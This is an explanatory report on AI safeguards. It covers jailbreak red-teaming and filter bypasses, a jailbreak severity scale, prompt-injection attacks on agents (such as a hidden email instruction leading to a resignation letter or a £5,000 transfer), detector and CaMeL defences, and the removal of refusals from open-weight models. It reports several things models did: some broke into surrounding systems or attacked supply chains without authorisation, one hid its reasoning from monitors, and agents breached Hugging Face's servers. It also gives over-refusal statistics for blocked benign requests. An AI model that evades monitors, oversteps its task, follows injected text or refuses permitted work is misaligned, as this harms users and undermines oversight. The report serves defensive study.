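Even a successful jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse, because the attacker has to make the model work in an awkward way. One workaround lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Filters can therefore reduce the quality of the help attackers get, as well as how often they get it. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, since the gap between 32% and 49% suggests that attackers can find workarounds that reduce performance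 less.

### What a universal jailbreak costs an expert

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs people to break these safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, gave the times as ten minutes and seven hours in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. But his team had broken every system it tested, and one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse took only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

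Davies found hardly any relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with ability explaining about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the progress in resistance to developers' effort and investment, such as adding separate classifiers.

The results from 2026 are no more reassuring. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its experts later took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI made a fix, but the institute couldn't verify it because of a configuration problem, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

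Having to spend six or seven hours finding a jailbreak may deter a bored teenager, but not a criminal gang. Only the first person to find it has to spend that time, since others can copy it. The delay is useful mainly because the attempts leave traces in the logs, so someone has to be reading them. Anthropic describes its aim as making jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

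### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with its safeguards on. It also released the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had kept an earlier model of this class from the public in April because its safeguards were not yet strong enough.

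Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flag one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, even for business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

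Some further safeguards were invisible. Anthropic said it would quietly make Fable less effective at helping to develop competing models, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted on a software developer's blog, Willison, 2026).

The filters withheld the ability from people who asked for it openly. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. With the filters on, the model made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Those tests didn't include attempts to get round the filters, which Anthropic tested separately with a bug bounty. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and outside testing firms didn't find one either. However, Anthropic reports that UK AISI made progress towards one in only a brief period with the model.

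Anthropic had set the threshold for blocking requests very low. The company uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless, and Fable's margin was much wider than any earlier model's. A wide margin annoys people, but it means that a jailbreak that moves the boundary a little may unlock only harmless requests.

A later post by Anthropic sets out where the boundary was supposed to lie:

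| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
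| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, and count any block as a false positive |

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals. Anthropic's filters could not enforce this rule because they screened the content of requests, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone.

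Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) links the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It gave the same problems to weaker models and found that several, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. On this view, the bypass unlocked only abilities that the filters blocked as a safety margin, and none that set Mythos apart from weaker models.

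This is a good argument about those particular flaws, but Anthropic's own table puts writing exploits in the high-risk group, so a filter that was supposed to block them failed, however easy the example. A regulator also has to worry about whether the same technique would have worked on something worse, and the fact that the reported outputs were ordinary doesn't settle that. Anthropic's post says the technique did not expose any of the model's unique abilities, but it gives no details of tests on harder problems. It also doesn't give the government's reasoning.

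Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop these requests, blocking them in Fable achieves little. Falling back to another model reduces risk only if that model is less capable of the dangerous task, and Anthropic's own comparison suggests that Opus 4.8 was not.

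The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders have confirmed only part of it. Amazon found the bypass and took part in the review, but the comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's. Anthropic also writes that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary of the agency's view. The government lifted the controls, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor, but it may also have thought that the bypass was serious and the repair good enough.

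CAISI's opinion would matter because it has found real flaws in filters before. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks that CAISI and UK AISI found in earlier filters and that the company used to improve them.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores four things:

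- *capability gain*, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- *breadth*, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- *ease of weaponization*, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- *discoverability*, or how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The sum gives a provisional level. Raters may raise it, for instance if there is no quick repair, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, raters assign CJS-0 and stop.

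Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, to show that a jailbreak's severity depends partly on what other tools can already do. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is sensible up to a point, since there's little use in treating an answer as an emergency when ten other products will give it. But the baseline includes rival AI models, so the same hacking help gets a lower rating as the industry becomes more dangerous. The rating also depends on a comparison that the developer is usually best placed to run, and the developer has an interest in the result. Anthropic's evidence would put Amazon's finding at or near zero, but a government that doubted that evidence would rate the finding differently on the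 same scale.

### Loosening the filters

After July, most of the changes loosened the filters instead. Fable had launched with almost all biology blocked, including people's questions about their own lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, had dropped by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had worked with outside experts to rewrite the classifier's constitution, describing the harmless uses in more detail, and then retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the post doesn't report how often it misses them.

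In September, Anthropic promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters, partly because the rules had changed. Fable 5.1 may now look for software flaws, although requests for exploit writing and penetration testing still go to an Opus model. Anthropic offered flaw-finding as a feature less than three months after a bypass involving it had taken Fable off the market. This may mean that the original bypass was minor, or that the acceptable level of risk changes quickly once customers complain.

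Anthropic also relaxed the log-keeping. It is building a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Until that's ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. The filters that act during a conversation still work for them, but Anthropic is much less able to notice a slow attack afterwards. If the 30 days of logs were making up for imperfect filters in June, another safeguard has to do that now.

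Anthropic uses identity checks to give professionals more access. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, is meant for vetted security and life-science workers. The access layer can distinguish between users when classifiers can't, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type the same question.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement more slowly. Its internal rules rate a model's hacking ability Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule this out for Astra and was pausing internal work that lacked tighter security. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed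 the company's first Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

In one assessment, GPT-6 Astra built a complete attack on a hardened web browser that let it run commands on the host computer. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 problems involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any of the seven hardest. Astra also found and exploited an unknown flaw in a widely used database system, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

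Ordinary users can't use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI gave that access to a small group of testers first, with defenders to follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Some of the scores OpenAI published for Astra's exploit writing come from a version with Daybreak Blue access, so they measure ability that the safeguards withhold from ordinary customers. The safeguards also block some useful work. Astra completed 100% of a set of tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws with Daybreak Blue access, and fewer without it.

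OpenAI put more effort than before into the model's own refusals. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI runs the system card's fixed jailbreak tests without the production filters. Those tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models, which makes the newer model look better by comparison. To test how well Astra's resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

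The results for biology show the usual trade, this time inside the model:

| Biology requests, model alone | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: unsafe responses | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual use: unsafe responses | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Benign: unnecessary refusals | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Unsafe answers to the worst requests nearly disappeared, while unnecessary refusals doubled. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that their mistakes will be less alike. That should help, but the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment also worked separately, and many of their programs still failed on the same inputs.

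Most of the filters described so far look for harmful users, but Astra might also do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI therefore runs a second set of monitors whenever the model uses tools. These check its written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. In a simulated hacking test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems outside its task in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But in simulations described in a UK AISI notice of 28 September, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

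This makes the monitors important, and they may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI points out that in most of these tests the model had been instructed to hide. Still, the company improved the model's refusals but lost some of its ability to check on the model from outside.

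### Keeping the filters working

The Fable and Astra cases suggest that filters can partly make up for a dangerous ability in the model. Filters can keep the ability from nearly everyone who has only a few minutes and no special skill, with drawbacks most customers will accept. They delay experts by only hours, and the developer has to use that time.

Keeping filters effective takes constant work. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It retrained the cybersecurity filter within three weeks of Amazon's report, rewrote the biology filter in August and changed the cybersecurity rules again in September. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against each new model and keeps a team on call around the clock. A filter that nobody maintained would become less effective as attackers learned its weak points, while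 the model's ability would remain just as dangerous. Test results that justified a release in June would be weak evidence of how well the same filter worked a year later.

The developer can maintain the filters this way only because it runs the model on computers it controls. The probe needs access to the model's internal calculations, and the logs and account bans depend on every request passing through a place where somebody can record it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within a day, a crude but effective measure, then retrain a classifier and give the new version to every user at once. These controls don't work once outsiders have the weights, because they can run the model without the filters.

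## Can the design of an agent contain a weakness that training has not removed?

Filters for malicious users are little help when the user is honest and the attack arrives in her email. An *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to act for someone, reads a lot of text by strangers, such as web pages, messages and shared documents. Any of those strangers can try prompt injection, and if it works, the agent may send an email or move money for the attacker.

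Some people who deal with prompt injection attacks doubt that they will ever go away. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned on 8 December 2025 that the attacks "may never be totally mitigated". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a post of 22 December 2025 about its web-browsing agent, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one of OpenAI's tests, an email in the user's inbox contained an injected instruction. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

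### One channel for instructions and data

Many older websites had a problem that looks similar. They built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers learned to prevent this attack, called SQL injection after the databases' language, by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

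A language model has no separate channel for instructions. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text, such as a stranger's email, into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. If a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, the model receives it in the same way as the recruiter's instructions. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are also tokens, and training makes the model less likely to follow the hidden instructions without ruling it out.

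David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model. He recommends relying more on ordinary software that limits what the system can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system's owner can't accept the remaining risk.

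### Making attacks fail more often

Training and detectors both lower the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a test that get past the safeguards. OpenAI trains a second model to attack its browsing agent. This model drafts an injection, tries it in a simulation of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. The attacking model has found strategies that OpenAI's human testers missed, some of which led the agent through dozens of harmful steps.

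Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, a post on the software company's engineering blog, describes a trade-off in how capable a detector should be. A small detector may miss a disguised instruction that the main model can follow, but a detector as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested one detector of each kind, separately and together. Both detectors belong to a set of safeguards that Meta, the researchers' employer, uses and gives away. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans incoming text for wording typical of attacks. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to read the agent's reasoning and actions and flag any departure from what the user asked for. The test used saved transcripts of ten models attempting the 97 realistic tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that pairs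 these tasks with prompt injections.

| | No detector | PromptGuard 2 | AlignmentCheck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 17.63% | 7.53% | 2.89% | 1.75% |
| Tasks completed when there was no attack | 47.73% | 47.01% | 43.09% | 42.68% |

PromptGuard let through 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their misses were independent, the two together would let through 7%, for an attack success rate of 1.23%. The measured rate is 1.4 times that, which indicates a fairly mild overlap. This may be because the detectors read different parts of the transcript. PromptGuard reads only what comes in from users and tools, and AlignmentCheck reads only what the agent writes.

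With both detectors running, the agents failed to finish about one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. AlignmentCheck caused most of that loss. Adding PromptGuard lowered the completion rate by only another 0.4 percentage points and stopped two in five of the attacks that AlignmentCheck missed.

The test was easy in some ways. It used only one type of attack, and the attackers couldn't adapt to the detectors because the transcripts already existed. An *adaptive test*, in which attackers know the defence and design their attempts to get past it, would probably have given worse results. Chennabasappa and colleagues also counted an attack as prevented if a detector flagged the transcript at any point, so a warning after the agent had sent the money could have counted as a success.

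### Agents with and without added safeguards

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its Claude models both with and without the extra safeguards that its products use:

| Model and test | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

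The first row comes from Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, in which the attacker tried and combined several known techniques. VentureBeat took the second row from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, and the third from the card of 28 May. The tests were different, so the rows don't show whether the models improved.

"Added safeguards" can mean very different amounts of protection. For Opus 4.5, an older set of safeguards had lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. For Opus 4.6, the safeguards stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded within 200 attempts. The setting mattered more than these safeguards for that model, since all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed even without safeguards.

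Repeated attempts helped the attacker against Opus 4.6, but less than they would have if each attempt were independent. Without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, 25 independent attempts would almost always include a success, but in about a fifth of the cases, all 200 attempts failed.

Newer models have resisted prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in July 2026. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. Without production safeguards, however, Opus 5.5 refused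 malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests, so resistance to injected instructions doesn't guarantee better refusals.

No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a very good result but doesn't show that the success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attacks may also differ from the tested ones, because attackers choose their own scenarios. If only one attack in 10,000 worked, a million encounters with malicious pages would still produce about 100 hijacked agents.

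Comparing companies is harder. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on the model's connections to other services, and reports a robustness score instead of an attack success rate.

### An assistant that reads email and pays bills

Suppose Maya runs a café and has an AI assistant that can read her email and pay from her bank account. She asks it to pay this month's £310 bill from the bakery. But a thief has got into the bakery's email system and hidden an instruction in the emailed bill for the assistant to send £5,000 to his account.

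If the assistant has full use of Maya's account, only the model's training and the detectors protect her. Google advises giving an assistant only the tools and powers its task needs, a principle called *least privilege*. Maya's bank could let the assistant pay only the suppliers she has saved, up to £400 a month each, and the bank's software would then reject the payment to the thief. David C advises designers to assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. With that access, the thief could still make Maya overpay her suppliers, but he couldn't pay himself.

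Permissions are often less precise than this. *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that Anthropic tells companies running its agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control, and that they should restrict which websites an agent can reach. But permission to reach a website covers whatever the agent does there. Limiting Maya's assistant to her bank's site wouldn't limit the size of a payment, so the bank's code has to do that.

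David C also cites a stricter rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads someone's text, it should then be able to do only what that person is allowed to do. After opening the bakery's email, Maya's assistant couldn't move her money, because the bakery can't. This would stop the theft, but also the payment she asked for. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

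Another option is to ask Maya to confirm each payment. OpenAI's browsing agent is designed to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This works if Maya reads the request and can tell when it's wrong. A transfer of £5,000 to a stranger would probably alarm her, but she might not notice two changed digits in the bakery's account number. If the assistant asks her forty times a day, she may stop reading the requests. Exame reports that Anthropic acknowledges this fatigue and recommends letting the agent work without approval inside fixed limits on files and network connections. The assistant could then ask Maya to confirm only large payments and payments to new payees, which are rare enough for her to check.

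### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more thorough design in 2025. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, separates the decision about what to do from the reading of untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes its parts. Applied to Maya's request, they would work like this:

1. A *privileged* model reads Maya's request but not her email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the bakery's latest bill, extract the amount, look up the bakery's account among her saved suppliers, and pay.
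2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. To extract the amount, the interpreter passes the email to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as £310.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The amount came from the email, and the account number came from Maya's saved suppliers.
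5. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the requested action and the labels, then allows or denies it. The policy is ordinary code that someone has written in advance. For Maya, it might require a saved account and an amount of no more than £400.

The hidden line now reaches only the quarantined model. It may cause that model to return the wrong amount, but it can't add a second payment to the program. If the model returns £5,000, the policy blocks the payment. At worst, Maya pays her own baker £400 instead of £310.

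Willison had already proposed splitting the work between two models, but an attacker who can't change the plan may still change the data it uses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an altered recipient address. Suppose Maya had asked the assistant to pay the account named in the email. With the split alone, the plan would send the money to whatever account the quarantined model returned. In CaMeL, the account number carries a label showing that it came from an email, so the policy can deny the payment.

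The same approach can work when several agents pass messages to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), agents treat injected content that reaches them through tools as untrusted data, so it can't influence their plans. Microsoft, which also uses detectors, has developed a related design called FIDES that controls how information flows through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

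### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL's guarantee is about actions. If the interpreter and the policy work correctly, and Maya's request contains nothing from the attacker, text in an email can't cause an action that isn't in the plan or get a value past a policy that forbids it. This holds whatever the email says and however many emails the attacker sends. OpenAI's December post says that the nature of prompt injection makes such firm guarantees "challenging", which is consistent with CaMeL's claim. CaMeL limits what an attack can do if the model fails to recognise it, but doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise it.

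The guarantee doesn't ensure that what the quarantined model returns is true. If Maya asks for a summary of her messages, an attacker might get a false claim into it that the bakery has changed banks, and she might then make the payment herself. The guarantee also doesn't protect her from a bad policy. If the policy accepted account numbers from emails, the software would allow a payment to an account number that an attacker had emailed.

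*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL is far more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the agent to a chosen set of tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The paper calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest".

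Chennabasappa and colleagues claim that their two detectors stop significantly more attacks than CaMeL with little loss in completed tasks. Even if that is right for AgentDojo, the detectors' 1.75% attack success rate could rise as soon as attackers change their wording, whereas the limits CaMeL places on an agent don't depend on wording.

CaMeL's main limitation is with requests that can't be planned without reading the untrusted text. If Maya says, "Do whatever my accountant asks in her email," the privileged model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to see the email. OpenAI advises users of its browsing agent to avoid broad requests of this kind, so people who want a safer agent lose some of the same usefulness with either system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the limitation will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That should help with complicated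 requests, but a better model still couldn't plan Maya's request without seeing the email. Somebody also has to write CaMeL's policies, which is manageable for a payment tool but much harder for an agent that can click on anything on the web.

### Complements or substitutes?

In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of research on agent safety, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. They call the safeguards at different stages "complementary, not substitutable" because failures spread from one stage to the next. A poisoned document distorts the agent's view of its task, which leads to a bad plan, then to harmful actions, and perhaps to a false memory that affects later tasks. They argue that controls on actions can't fully neutralise poisoning at the first stage, and that good perception doesn't remove the need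 for controls on actions. An agent therefore needs protection at most or all stages, and the limitations of one safeguard are a reason to add others.

They base this on how agents work and on a review of other research, not on an experiment that removes one layer at a time. LlamaFirewall's results fit their view, since its two detectors work better together than either does alone. CaMeL also fits, because it separates trusted from untrusted text when the agent reads, locks the plan, and checks each action, rather than only checking at the end. The policy in Maya's example would be useless if the interpreter failed to track where the account number came from.

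But the claim is too strong for some harms. Suppose Maya's bank keeps the £400 limit and the rule about saved suppliers but stops using PromptGuard. More injections may fool the model, but the most she can overpay the bakery is still £90. For theft by bank transfer, the design offsets the model's weakness, so the detector is optional. However, the bank couldn't safely remove the limit and rely on a detector with a known miss rate.

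Qi and colleagues are right about harms that don't require a forbidden action. The policy allows a false amount under £400, and a false memory may mislead the agent next month. When Maya asks only for a summary of her email, the policy has no payment to check, so she depends on the model's training, the detectors and her own suspicion.

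## Which risks can later layers not repair?

The payment limit protected Maya because her bank ran the code that enforced it, and because it worked whether or not anyone noticed the attack. Later layers don't always have these advantages. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the safeguards around it. A detector can miss a fault that stays hidden during testing, or a harm made up of many parts that each look harmless. If a thousand products use the same faulty model, fixing one product leaves the others at risk.

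### When the attacker runs the model

Anyone can download, run and alter an *open-weight* model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that it is useful for developers to release filters alongside such a model, but that disabling them is "trivial" for users. Someone planning an attack won't install the filters, though an honest company may well do so.

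OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The accompanying *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that businesses will sometimes need to add safeguards to match the "system-level protections" around the models OpenAI runs itself. It also warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that a business can run as its own filter. These safeguards help a bank that wants to prevent its assistant from causing harm, but they don't stop someone who runs the model without them in order to cause harm.

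The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded copy includes them, but people remove them. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists more than 6,000 models whose refusals were removed with one technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Many of these uploads may have hardly any users, but their number shows that removing refusals no longer takes rare skill.

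Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's filters, just like someone who downloads an open model, and the stolen model may be more dangerous. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model behind different filters, so stolen Fable weights would give the thief something close to Mythos. The more a developer relies on filters to contain an ability, the more protection it loses if the weights leak, so the security of the weights has to be at least as good as the filters are supposed to be.

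Running a model without the developer's filters can help defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. Those models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

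### Judging a model with nothing around it

A developer that plans to publish weights can't count on any filter to reduce the risk, so it has to show that the model is acceptable on its own, even after someone has tampered with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, criticises earlier open releases for reporting only how often the published version refused unsafe requests, since an attacker can modify the model first.

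OpenAI therefore did what an attacker might do and *fine-tuned* gpt-oss-120b, training the finished model further to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The altered model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in both fields. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that it also did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below High. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and, in METR's view, at least partly addressed all six urgent ones.

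This is fairly strong evidence about what an attacker could have done in August 2025, because few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI can. It is weaker evidence about later years, because somebody may find a better way to draw abilities out of the same weights. OpenAI could then repeat the test, but it couldn't take the weights back.

Few other developers had published anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025, one per organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report covered tests of a tampered model, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Some of these developers may have done more than they reported.

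Practice has improved since then, at least as developers describe it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released two open-weight models called Inkling and Inkling-Small in the summer of 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do. The company recommends widening access in steps, for example by offering a monitored service before publishing any weights. This lets a developer keep its higher layers while it learns how people use the model. The developer gives up those layers when it publishes the weights, so it has to learn what it needs from them before then.

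In December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models, published a policy that treats its online service and its downloadable weights as separate releases. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the website doesn't authorise a download. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service, and will sort them into three tiers in each of four areas of risk:

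| Ability in one area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may release them |
| At or above the strongest open-weight model | Further analysis, mitigation and approval |
| At the global frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

Testing without the service's safeguards is right for an open release. The tiers are harder to defend, because they depend on other companies' models. If a rival publishes something dangerous, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model falls into the lowest tier. Thinking Machines Lab reasoned similarly when it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. That may well be true of each release, but it doesn't establish that their combined risk is acceptable.

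### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to use what it knows. A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on the same collection with certain biology removed. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

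The filter worked in two stages, much like the cascades that check a chatbot's traffic. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the main collection with very little computation. A classifier then assessed the remaining documents to determine which to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that removed every document flagged by the word search, including harmless ones.

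The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about dual-use biology that were related to weapons work but not dangerous themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test, so they removed questions that a model could answer correctly without reading them. In a harder format, where the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

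O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of biology, over 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models still resisted, for more than ten times as long as models protected only by later training. One such later method, *circuit breaking*, trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly removed this protection, but it didn't restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

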